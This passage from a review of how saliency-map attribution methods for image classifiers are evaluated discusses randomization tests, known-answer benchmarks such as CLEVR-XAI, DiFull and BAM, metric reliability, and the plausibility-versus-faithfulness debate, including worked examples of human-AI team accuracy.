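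- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16. Only SSIM detected a change in the maps of its method, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56.
- *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and reports rank correlation and HOG after full randomization.
- *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. Fresh noise would get almost full marks.

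*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts, makes a more useful change by comparing the trained network's map with those of five random networks, and then comparing both kinds of map with the input. The second comparison can show whether two maps are alike only because both copy the input.

### What passing and failing prove

If randomizing the whole network changes its output but not the map for a picture, that map is no evidence of what the network learned, because it looks the same with or without training. A similar map after randomizing only the top layers shows much less, because the network may still rely on the same parts of the picture. Failing this test on one dataset also does not show that the method would fail on another.

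Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. The one-pixel map of the cow image would pass if its position depended on the weights, even if it never landed on a pixel that the model used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the test necessary but not sufficient. In *GeoXplain* (2026), the maps from three methods became almost constant when Aurora, a weather-forecasting network, was given random weights. The paper says this rules out maps that depend only on the weather data or the way the software draws them, but does not show that the trained network's maps are scientifically valid.

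Two networks that always give the same output should also get the same maps. Checking this catches errors that the randomization test misses. In one such test, listed by Dembinsky and colleagues, Kindermans and colleagues shifted every input by a constant without changing the network's output, and some methods gave different maps. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies the idea to networks that compute the same function with different weights. Fresh noise passes the randomization test but fails this one. When only the weights change, an edge detector passes this test even though it fails the randomization test.

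### More plausible maps from robust networks

Networks that are robust to small changes in the input tend to have cleaner-looking maps that fit the object better. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) asked whether these maps are also more faithful. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained on noisy pictures and with a Bayesian network, which uses probability distributions in place of fixed weights. They did not test adversarial training, which produces many of the best-looking maps.

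Deletion and insertion tests gave contradictory answers. Grad-CAM came last or second to last of six methods on deletion for all three networks, but first on insertion. The team therefore devised a test that removes nothing. It repeatedly adds a small multiple of the map to the picture,

*x*ₛ₊₁ = *x*ₛ + 0.1*a*

where *a* is the map, and records how fast the network's accuracy falls. A steeper fall than random noise causes counts as evidence of faithfulness.

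No network was consistently the most explainable across one set of everyday pictures and three sets of medical images. The Bayesian network did best with plain gradient maps, but not with all methods. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that robust networks in general may not have more faithful maps, even though their maps are more plausible.

The test itself favors the gradient method and SmoothGrad. A gradient is by definition the direction in which a small step changes the output fastest, so their good results were to be expected. The team also applied Grad-CAM to the first convolutional layer instead of the last, where it normally works best. Robust networks are built to resist small changes, so their maps would look less faithful if the comparison with random noise did not fully correct for this.

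There is a theoretical argument that adversarial training really does improve the maps. For Wang and colleagues, a map should describe the classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another. They prove that if the gradient changes slowly around a picture, it must be close to the direction that leads straight across the nearest boundary. On ImageNet, the difference between the gradient and this direction was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. Some of that drop may come from smaller gradients, which would shrink any difference between maps.

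The argument makes it plausible that adversarial training makes gradient maps more accurate, at least as descriptions of nearby boundaries. But Wang and colleagues judged their maps partly by overlap with bounding boxes, which cannot confirm that a map is faithful to the model. A cleaner map of the robust network is also no evidence about the ordinary network that the robust one replaces.

### Selecting for plausible maps

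Choosing methods by plausibility favours those that take their structure from the picture. Suppose a model gets a share *s* of its evidence from the object, and a researcher can blend the faithful map with a traced outline of the object, giving the outline a weight of *t*. The share of the blended map that falls on the object is

(1 − *t*)*s* + *t*

Unless the faithful map's score, *s*, is already 1, the blended map's score rises steadily with *t*, the outline's share of the blend. If *s* is 0.7, the faithful map scores 0.7, an equal blend scores 0.85, and the outline alone scores 1. A researcher who tunes the method to raise the score will replace information about the model with information about the picture. This can happen unintentionally, through many small choices about smoothing, thresholds or which variant to publish.

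Training an explainer network to match object masks or human rationales has the same effect, but faster. The explainer can reach a perfect score by learning to find objects, without using the model. If the training data include only models that rely on the object, the score will not show this.

Wang and Wang show how the same pressure can lead evaluators to reject a correct map. They took a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which each pixel's contribution can be calculated exactly, and raised the weight of the top left pixel equally for every class. The classifier's answers did not change, and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the top left pixel now contributed most to each class score, so the pointing game result for the exact map fell from 100% to 0%. An edge detector's result would not have changed. The exact map correctly shows what produced each score, although the top left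 pixel cannot explain why one digit scored higher than another, since it adds the same amount to every class.

In another experiment, they altered ImageNet photographs imperceptibly so that an untrained VGG-16 network classified 99.956% of them correctly, compared with 0.102% before. Grad-CAM's maps for this network looked much less convincing than those for a trained one. A researcher judging by appearance would blame Grad-CAM, although the untrained network does not recognize objects the way a trained one does.

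People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as two studies cited by Adebayo and colleagues had already demonstrated by 2018.

Adding a randomization test to the selection process removes methods that ignore the model altogether, but it would not remove the equal blend above, because half of that map still changes with the weights. Picking the method whose maps change most does not help either, since that favours noise. To detect the blend, a researcher has to test it on a model known to use something other than the object, where the traced half of the map will be in the wrong place.

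## Testing the criteria where the model's reasons are known

Researchers can design the images, the task or the network so that some parts of the input are certain, or nearly certain, to be irrelevant to the model's output. Any attribution to those parts then reflects an error in the attribution method rather than something the model relies on.

### Questions about artificial scenes

Arras and colleagues built their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, from computer-generated pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. Each of the 10,000 pictures contains 3 to 10 objects in random positions and comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that writes each question can identify the object it is about and mark that object's exact pixels as the annotation mask. The model, a Relation Network, takes in the picture and the question together and correctly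 answers 98.2% of the 39,761 questions about single objects.

The network could hardly reach that accuracy without looking at the target object, because the empty background is the same for every answer. But it may also use other cues. Arras and colleagues concede that an object's shadow could reveal its shape, and the network might judge whether a sphere is tiny by comparing it with its neighbours. They checked their assumption with questions about colour, which only the object itself can answer. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, so they conclude that the network focuses on the target whatever the question. Because that check depends on the same attribution maps it is meant to validate, editing the pictures would have been a more direct test.

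The table gives the average scores for some of the methods on correctly answered questions. Large targets are those with at least 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, any object | Mass accuracy, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
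| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| DeConvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

These are best-case scores. The researchers tried several variants of most methods, along with ten ways of combining the scores for red, green and blue, and reported whichever did best on the benchmark. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would have had a mass accuracy of 0.27 instead of 0.71. Nobody can tune a method this way on an ordinary model, because the model's reasons aren't known. Samek, one of the three researchers, also helped to develop LRP, the method that scored highest.

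Object size affects the ranking here too. On large targets, the plain gradient overtakes SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients.

Grad-CAM probably came last more because of this network than because of a general weakness in the method. The network has only four convolutional layers, and it identifies the object the question refers to in the layers after them. Grad-CAM averages the gradient, which discards most of the information about which object that is. Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM has a similar weakness at the earlier layers of an image classifier.

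Guided Backpropagation did fairly well although it had failed the randomization test. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomization is too far removed from the actual prediction task to compare methods precisely. Guided Backpropagation put 72% of its attribution on objects and 58% on the target, so about four fifths of the attribution on objects was on the right one. This shows that the method was not simply copying the picture, which would have spread the attribution over all the objects. Still, 28% fell outside every object, compared with 4% for LRP.

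### Tiled pictures and disconnected outputs

In the grid pointing game, researchers tile several photographs of different classes into one picture and make an attribution map for one of the classes. Despite the name, the score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell, not whether the map's peak falls there. In a 2×2 grid of equal cells, a uniform map scores 0.25.

The known answer in a grid test depends on the assumption that each cell contains evidence only for its own class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) built its grids from photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, which makes it unlikely that one cell contains much evidence for another cell's class. But the network still processes the whole grid. If two cells show different breeds of dog, fur in one can raise the score for the other,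 and a map that highlights both may be right.

The DiFull test changes the network so that pixels outside a grid cell cannot affect that cell's output. It passes each photograph in the grid through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own final classification step. Any attribution outside the cell is therefore wrong. The grid also has the same class in two opposite corners, to expose methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not the output depends on it.

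Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method for each test, using VGG11 and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. The two tests gave nearly opposite results:

- In the grid pointing game, gradient-based maps of the input pixels were close to chance, while Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer did well.
- On DiFull, gradient-based maps were nearly perfect, while Grad-CAM highlighted both corners with the repeated class although only one could affect the output.

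Gradient methods cannot fail DiFull because the gradient of an output with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, so their near-perfect scores are less impressive than they seem. DiFull also does not test whether a map highlights the right pixels within the correct cell, a limitation that Rao and colleagues acknowledge. It is useful for detecting false attribution, and it detected Grad-CAM's.

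Grad-CAM's lead in the grid pointing game also shrinks in a fair comparison. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, which is easier than tracing the output back to the pixels. Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied it to the same late layer.

In the grid pointing game, researchers assume which cell the model relies on. Blurring the maps greatly improved Integrated Gradients' score in this test on VGG11, and the widest blur raised it above Grad-CAM's. On DiFull, where the setup guarantees which cell the model relies on, the same blurring slightly lowered the scores because it spread attribution across the borders between cells.

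The improvement may still be genuine, because blurring lets positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the correct cell has two pixels with scores of +3 and −1, and another cell has two with +2 and −2. If only positive scores count, the correct cell gets 3/5 of the attribution. If blurring first merges each pair, the totals are +2 and 0, and the correct cell gets all of it. Letting scores cancel is a reasonable way to summarize contributions that add up to the output. But blurring the gradient multiplied by the input brought no consistent improvement on ResNet18, or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalization, a step that recentres the signals between layers. Rao and colleagues think this step scrambles the signs of the contributions.

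### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a benchmark built on 100,000 pictures made by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appears in every scene equally often, so the object gives no clue to the scene. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 network to name the object and another to name the scene.

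A dog's importance is known only in relative terms: it matters more to the object network than to the scene network. Removing the objects confirmed this difference. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. This is stronger evidence of what the networks use than CLEVR-XAI offers, although it does not give the correct score for any pixel.

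For the scene network, a map that highlights the dog is plausible and wrong, and a localization score with the dog as its mask would favour it. Yang and Kim therefore used three other measures:

- How much more attribution does the object get from the object network than from the scene network? Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast of any map-producing method.
- In what share of pictures does the scene network's map give the pasted object less attribution than the piece of scene it covers? Chance is about 50%, and Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best.
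- Does the map stay the same when researchers add a dog-like patch that they have optimized to leave the output almost unchanged? All the methods except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the patch much more attribution in over 80% of pictures.

The plain gradient did poorly on the contrast between networks, though it did well on the other two measures. The scaling may be partly responsible. Yang and Kim rescale each map to the range 0 to 1 and average it over the object, so a speckled map with a few high values has a low average for both networks, and the two averages can't differ much.

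The experiments also varied how informative the dog was about the scene class. When dogs appeared in only one of the ten classes during training, bamboo forest, removing the dog from pictures of that class lowered accuracy from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The attribution that Grad-CAM gave to the dog closely tracked this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed and still showed the dog's outline.

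### Whether sparser, smoother or more human-like maps win

None of these three studies scored its maps for sparsity or spatial coherence, or compared them with reasons that people had marked. Their rankings therefore give only indirect evidence of whether the more accurate maps were also sparser, smoother or more human-like, since this has to be inferred from how each method's maps typically look.

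| Method | Typical look | CLEVR-XAI | Grid pointing game | DiFull | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | smooth patches | last of 11 | good | marks an irrelevant cell | best overall |
| Gradient | speckled | 8th of 11 | near chance | near perfect | good on two of three measures |
| Integrated Gradients | speckled, usually sparser | 3rd of 11 | near chance | near perfect | highlights the irrelevant patch |
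| Guided Backpropagation | clean outlines | middle | poor | near perfect | poor |

Neither smooth nor speckled maps consistently perform better, and sparsity is no better as a guide. Suwal and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients maps are sparser than plain gradient maps. Integrated Gradients is also more accurate than plain gradients on CLEVR-XAI, but more error-prone on BAM. These comparisons don't separate the maps' appearance from other differences between methods and networks. A simple, direct test would be to calculate the Gini index of each CLEVR-XAI map and check whether it predicts accuracy among objects of similar size.

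Agreement with human reasoning is harder to test this way, because in most of the benchmarks the region a person would mark is also the one the model should use. Someone asked about the tiny cyan sphere would mark the sphere, so CLEVR-XAI cannot distinguish a faithful method from one that highlights whatever the question mentions. DiFull and the scene network in BAM can be used to make this distinction. In DiFull, a person asked to mark the evidence for "cat" in a grid with two cats would probably mark both, as Grad-CAM does, although only one of them affects the output.

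### Reliability and validity

Researchers can use known answers to test the scores as well as the maps, but few known answers exist, so several groups have borrowed methods from psychological testing. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Suppose a localization score ranks the four maps for a thousand pictures like the cow image, and always puts the cow map first and the grass map last. The score is perfectly reliable, but it is not a valid measure of faithfulness because the model uses the grass.

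Checking validity requires the correct maps, whereas checking reliability does not. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, relied on the fact that an unreliable measure cannot be valid. They treated each picture as a judge that ranks the attribution methods and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every picture produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable.

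One study tested deletion scores and a related correlation score on 10,000 small photographs, using one network, four attribution methods and an edge detector. The highest alpha, which measures agreement across photographs, was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, because results for the edge detector were more consistent across photographs than results for the attribution methods. Alpha therefore depends on which methods a researcher includes, and one obvious outlier can raise it.

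A low alpha does not prove that the score is at fault. If one method is better for frogs and another for trucks, even a perfect score would rank them differently from picture to picture. Averages over many pictures can also be stable when the rankings on individual pictures are not.

The other results of Tomsett and colleagues are harder to excuse. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, that method ranked last and the edge detector, which never uses the network, ranked first. An edge detector gives low scores to plain areas, and painting over a plain area removes little that the network needs. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average also changed which method ranked first in the highest-first test.

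Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found higher reliability with scores based on image mosaics. Each mosaic has two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, and the main score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target photographs. For ResNet-50, reliability (alpha) was 0.88 when the classes were tabby cats and sports cars and 0.71 across all ImageNet classes. For VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. They used more methods than Tomsett and colleagues, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

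Consistency did not show which method was best. The other scores, which also count negative attribution, generally ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map with all its attribution on a single pixel could get a perfect mosaic score if that pixel were in the right photograph. A highly reliable mosaic score can therefore still favour a useless map.

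Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a tool that tests whether a score holds steady under slight disturbances of the picture or the network and changes under severe ones. Hedström, Weber and colleagues applied the same kind of check to the randomization tests. In the MetaQuantus paper's opening example, the gradient method ranks first or last of three depending on which faithfulness score is used, which shows why researchers badly need a way to choose between scores.

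However, a score can pass both checks without measuring faithfulness. For example, the Gini index could pass by staying steady under slight noise and shifting when random weights make a map more scattered. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues accept that they can test only reliability. They add that even artificial datasets may not supply the correct maps, because a trained network may not use the features the dataset's designers intended.

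### Dummy methods

Some maps should rank low on any measure of faithfulness. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues added three dummy methods to nine real ones: random noise, an edge detector and a smooth blob in the centre of the image. They ranked all twelve using 14 scores on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 smaller ones.

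None of the faithfulness scores they tested ranked all three dummies near the bottom for every network and dataset. On ResNet-50, two deletion tests ranked random noise highly, which fits Wang and Wang's finding that scattered deletions do disproportionate damage. One score, which checks whether the output keeps rising as important pixels are restored, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another. Random noise also did well when the team randomized the weights, as expected from Binder and colleagues' criticism.

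The Gini index and entropy ranked the twelve methods almost identically, with a rank correlation between 0.94 and 1, so reporting both adds little. Neither correlated significantly with any faithfulness score, but with only twelve methods and a correction for many comparisons, the study could have detected only strong correlations.

Stassin and colleagues also varied the replacement for deleted pixels (black, white or two kinds of random value). Some of the resulting rankings correlated below 0.2 with one another when the deletion test removed single pixels, but the correlations stayed above 0.85 when it removed whole patches. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also argues that the choice of replacement strongly affects which method wins. Because papers choose differently, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) considers it impossible to compare methods reliably across papers, and it fixes all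 the settings in advance. This makes its own results comparable, but a fixed setting can still favour one kind of map.

### How blurring changes the other scores

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, noticed that sparse maps did well on some tests and broad ones on others. To test whether the maps' form caused this, they blurred the maps from two methods and scored them again on ResNet-50. Average drop is the percentage of the class score that the network loses when they multiply the image by the map, which darkens areas with low attribution scores.

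| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 96.9% | 81.7% |
| The same, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 45.0% | 82.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| The same, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 49.1% | 89.0% |

Blurring a map adds no information from the network, yet it halved the average drop. Multiplying a photograph by a sparse map leaves it almost black, so the network can recognize very little. Blurring also improved the insertion score and worsened the deletion score, so a researcher who reports only insertion will tend to find smooth maps more faithful, while one who reports only deletion will tend to find them less faithful. Blurring makes a map both smoother and less sparse, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of smoothness and sparsity.

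The pointing game score hardly changed, and from picture to picture it correlated little with any of the other scores. Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the pointing game is a poor way to judge explanations. They also report that pictures with good insertion scores usually had bad deletion scores, with correlations of about −0.7, and infer that the two tests are based on opposite ideas of a good explanation. The network's confidence may explain some of this negative correlation. A picture that the network recognizes easily keeps a high class score throughout both tests, which counts as good for insertion and bad for deletion whatever the map shows.

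### Whether the results transfer to ordinary models

Vandersmissen and Oramas object that results on artificial pictures offer little guarantee of how a method will perform on realistic ones. Tomsett and colleagues found some evidence for this. In early experiments, they worked out the correct maps for very simple models and generated pictures, but the results did not predict what they later found with a more complex network and real photographs. Grad-CAM's results also support the objection, since it came last on CLEVR-XAI but did very well on BAM.

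Yang and Kim reply that an artificial benchmark is an easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too, although passing it guarantees nothing. This argument is good when the test resembles a simpler version of the real task. It applies well to BAM, which uses an ordinary ResNet-50 and pieces of real photographs, and to a lesser extent to DiFull, which keeps the trained weights of ordinary networks but rewires the output. It applies less well to CLEVR-XAI, because Grad-CAM's failure there probably depends on an unusual network.

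Transfer also matters less for judging the criteria than for choosing a method. The claim that smoother or more plausible maps are more faithful is general, so a single network whose reasons are known can refute it. The scene network in BAM refutes it for plausibility.

Researchers choosing an attribution method can test the candidates on a model that resembles the one they want to explain but has a known shortcut. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a procedure for text, devised by Bastings and colleagues. They add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and verify that the trained model relies on it. They then check whether each method ranks that word among the most important.

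*XAI-Units* (2025) instead writes the models by hand as formulas and derives the correct scores from them, relative to a chosen baseline. This makes it certain what each model computes, but the models are much simpler than the ones people want explained. A model with a planted shortcut can be as large and realistic as the researcher likes, but the correct score is known for only one feature.

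## Whether plausible maps help the people who use them

Agreement with people's reasons is poor evidence that a map is faithful, but plausible maps might still be more useful. A doctor may use a map to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, and an engineer may use one to find out why a classifier fails. Researchers disagree about whether plausibility helps or harms these people.

### The case for plausibility

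The main argument for plausibility is that people learn nothing from a highlighted region unless they recognize what it shows. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility among their goals for explanations because they think it makes them easier to interpret and accept. They note that most authors count it as part of interpretability. They want the map to show the model focusing on what a person would focus on, and the attribution method to behave as people expect, for instance by giving different maps for different inputs.

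*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that users may gain more from explanations that fit their context and existing knowledge than from full algorithmic detail. Users in the study found technically correct explanations unintelligible and never asked how the algorithm worked. But one expert in the study warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in critical medical uses. People who aren't interested in how an algorithm works may still care whether the explanation they get is the real reason for its output.

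The argument from recognition supports a weaker conclusion than its defenders want. A map must be legible to be understood, but it doesn't have to agree with human reasons, because people can recognize a highlighted feature without thinking it is a good reason. Anyone can recognize the bottom row in the grass map and understand that the model relies on grass, while thinking that this is a bad way to detect cows.

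Plausibility also depends on the viewer. A radiologist may recognize a sign of disease in a region that means nothing to a patient. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticizes evaluations of plausibility for ignoring expertise and for comparing an explanation with only one human explanation when several may be valid.

### The proposal to drop the criterion

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because it creates a conflict of interest. People who receive an explanation want to understand how the system reached its decision, but explanations designed to be plausible serve to persuade them that the decision is correct.

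Jin, Li and Hamarneh go further in the 2025 revision of their paper and argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimize attribution methods. Models make errors and learn biases and shortcuts, and they sometimes find useful patterns that people have missed. One of the main purposes of an explanation is to reveal these departures from what people expect, but revealing them does not raise a method's plausibility score. Jin and colleagues compare explanations to peer reviewers and opposition parties, who would do a poor job of finding faults if they were rewarded for making everything look fine.

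Researchers can train a model to use the features that people use, and more plausible maps can then reflect a real change in the model. Switching to a different attribution method cannot improve what the model has learned.

Their case also rests on claims about understanding, transparency and trust.

### Understanding

Jin, Li and Hamarneh claim that plausible features are sufficient but not necessary for understanding. They illustrate this with three explanations of a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies. The first, a mask highlighting implausible features, is harder to interpret than the second, a mask highlighting the features people use, because viewers already know how those features bear on the answer. The third highlights implausible features but adds text describing them, and people can follow it too. Researchers who select for plausibility would overlook the third explanation.

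They add that understanding doesn't necessarily rise steadily with the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, an increase from 0.1 to 0.4 may not help at all if the highlighted features remain ambiguous.

Viewers may need to recognize the feature an explanation names in order to understand it, but they don't have to agree that the feature is a good reason. A defender of plausibility could fairly argue that the text in the third explanation works because it names something the viewer recognizes, but this only supports the need for recognition.

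The claim that plausible features are sufficient is harder to accept. If the model uses the grass but the map highlights the cow, the map's features are plausible, but a viewer would come away with a false belief about the model. Plausible features can be enough to make people feel they understand the model, but real understanding also requires a faithful map. Even a faithful map can mislead. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns that users may infer things an explanation doesn't convey, and proposes giving them additional explanations to prevent this.

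### Transparency

Jin, Li and Hamarneh say researchers should measure transparency by faithfulness. They argue that transparency is independent of plausibility given the map, meaning that once we know the map, we learn nothing more about how well it reflects the model from how closely it matches a person's reasons.

The two scores can still be related across attribution methods, because different methods produce different maps and the map affects both scores. Suppose the model uses the four cow pixels. Switching from a method that returns the grass map to one that returns the cow map raises both plausibility and faithfulness from 0 to 1, so the scores have a perfect positive correlation. If the model uses the grass instead, the same switch raises plausibility from 0 to 1 but lowers faithfulness from 1 to 0, so the correlation is perfectly negative.

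Even for a fixed map, matching people's reasons and matching the features the model uses may not be independent. People labelled the training pictures, so an accurate model may often use the same features as people. If it does, a map that matches people's reasons is more likely to match the model's features too. How much more likely depends on the model and the task, and would have to be measured.

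Jin, Li and Hamarneh use the independence claim to suggest that differences in faithfulness probably do not affect their results on plausibility, though they also call for experiments to check. The claim doesn't support that suggestion, but they are still right to advise that a researcher who wants to know whether a map is faithful should test its faithfulness.

### Trust

Plausible explanations seem to make people more willing to accept individual predictions. Jin, Li and Hamarneh analysed 744 decisions by doctors who saw an AI's suggestion for an MRI case and rated how plausible its explanation was from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed. After adjusting for how easy each case was, they estimated that doctors would agree with the AI 94% of the time when they rated the explanation above 5, and 77% of the time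 otherwise.

The study attributes the difference of 17 percentage points to plausibility. But doctors may have rated explanations more highly because they already agreed with the prediction, and adjusting for the difficulty of the case does not rule this out. The study also acknowledges that agreement differs from acceptance, because a doctor may have reached the same answer independently.

They then argue that raising trust in each prediction does not build trust in the system as a whole. According to the theories of trust they draw on, people come to trust a system partly because they can predict its behaviour, including its failures. A good explanation should therefore lower a user's trust in a bad prediction. If explanations make bad predictions look convincing, users will eventually feel deceived and stop trusting the system.

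This is plausible for users who find out when the system was wrong, but those who rarely find out could go on trusting a bad system for a long time, which is arguably worse. The argument also isn't supported by any data on how users' trust changes over time.

The choice of attribution method may not affect trust much. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found no difference in trust between users of three methods whose maps look very different. They also cite a review by Rong and colleagues in which only about half of the studies found that explanations increased trust compared with no explanation or a random one.

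### Misleading explanations

Jin, Li and Hamarneh call an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the prediction is wrong. In their example, an AI is right 90% of the time, and a more plausible explanation method leads doctors to accept an additional 5% of its predictions. If the AI is as accurate on these extra cases as on the rest, doctors accept wrong predictions in another 10% × 5% = 0.5% of all cases.

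That calculation leaves out the mistakes the doctors would have made without the AI. If they would have been right in 80% of the extra cases, they would have been wrong in 20% × 5% = 1% of all cases. Accepting the AI's answer then halves the errors in those extra cases, even though it increases the number of misleading explanations.

To test whether more plausible methods mislead more often, they trained five networks to grade brain tumours from MRI scans. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and had an average accuracy of 89%. The researchers then applied 16 attribution methods to 74 test scans for each network, or 370 cases per method. They measured plausibility *P* as the share of the important features that lay inside the tumour mask, and counted an explanation as misleading if

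*P* − *p*(correct grade) > 0.75

where *p*(correct grade) is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Methods with higher average plausibility had more misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because plausibility is part of the definition of a misleading explanation. All 16 methods explained the same predictions, so *p*(correct grade) was the same for every method and only *P* varied. A method whose maps never put more than 75% of the important features inside the tumour could not have any misleading explanations, however useless its maps were. This definition therefore made a high correlation likely.

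It would be more useful to compare a method's maps for right predictions with its maps for wrong ones. Suppose one method's maps have an average plausibility of 0.9 for right predictions and 0.8 for confidently wrong ones, while another's always score 0.5. The first method produces many misleading explanations and the second produces none, but only the first gives users any hint of which predictions are wrong.

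Some of the misleading maps may also have been faithful. A network has to grade a tumour from its appearance, and it can use the right part of the image but still get the grade wrong. A faithful map would then highlight the tumour and count as misleading. A careful doctor can also examine the right part of a scan and reach the wrong diagnosis. Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that good reasons for a wrong conclusion are always logically invalid, but this applies the standard of deductive logic to a judgement based on uncertain evidence.

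Misleading explanations are a danger, but the attribution method is not always at fault. When the model uses the right part of the input but still gives the wrong answer, the user needs something other than a map of that part. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggested also showing users the second most likely answer with its own explanation, which might prompt them to question the first.

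The methods also differed in faithfulness, which could have affected the result. Jin, Li and Hamarneh looked separately at five methods with similar faithfulness scores and saw the same tendency, but five were too few for a statistical test. Two of the five were Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the randomization test.

### When a person and an AI can beat either alone

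Jin, Li and Hamarneh's most precise result concerns a person who receives advice from an AI and either accepts it or gives their own answer. Let *m* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's. They prove that if plausibility is independent of whether the AI is right, and the person uses only plausibility to decide whether to accept, then the team's accuracy *t* cannot exceed the better of the two:

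*t* ≤ max(*h*, *m*)

If a person accepts an AI's advice regardless of whether it is correct, the two together cannot be more accurate than the better of them alone. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and the person in 70%, their errors are independent, and the person accepts 90% of the advice. Out of 1,000 cases, the person accepts the AI's answer in 900, of which 720 are right, and uses their own judgement in the other 100, of which 70 are right. The total is 790, or 79%, which is worse than the AI alone. Because acceptance is unrelated to correctness, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of 80% and 70%, so it cannot exceed 80%.

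Now suppose the explanations help the person to tell good advice from bad, so that they accept 95% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice:

1. The AI is right in 800 cases. The person accepts its answer in 760 of them and rejects it in 40, where their own judgement is right 28 times.
2. The AI is wrong in 200 cases. The person accepts its answer in 80 of them and rejects it in 120, where their own judgement is right 84 times.
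3. The total is 760 + 28 + 84 = 872, or 87.2%.

The team now does better than either member. In general, if the person accepts a share *r* of the right advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice, and the errors are independent, then

*t* = *h* + *m*(1 − *h*)*r* − *h*(1 − *m*)*w*

The second term counts the human errors that the AI corrects. The third counts the cases where the person would have been right but accepted wrong advice. Setting *t* > *m* gives the condition in the paper's second theorem for an AI that is more accurate than the person:

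*r* > [*h*(1 − *m*)*w* + *m* − *h*] / [*m*(1 − *h*)]

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person accepts the AI's wrong advice in 40% of the cases where their own answer was right, they must accept its correct advice in more than 65% of the cases where their own answer was wrong to be more accurate than the AI.

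| Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 79.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 78.8% |
| 65% | 40% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 40% | 87.2% |
| 98% | 70% | 83.7% |

The second row shows that some ability to tell good advice from bad isn't always enough. The last row shows that a more persuasive method can reduce accuracy by making every explanation more plausible. Compared with the row above, the person accepts slightly more correct advice but much more wrong advice, and the team's accuracy falls by 3.5 points.

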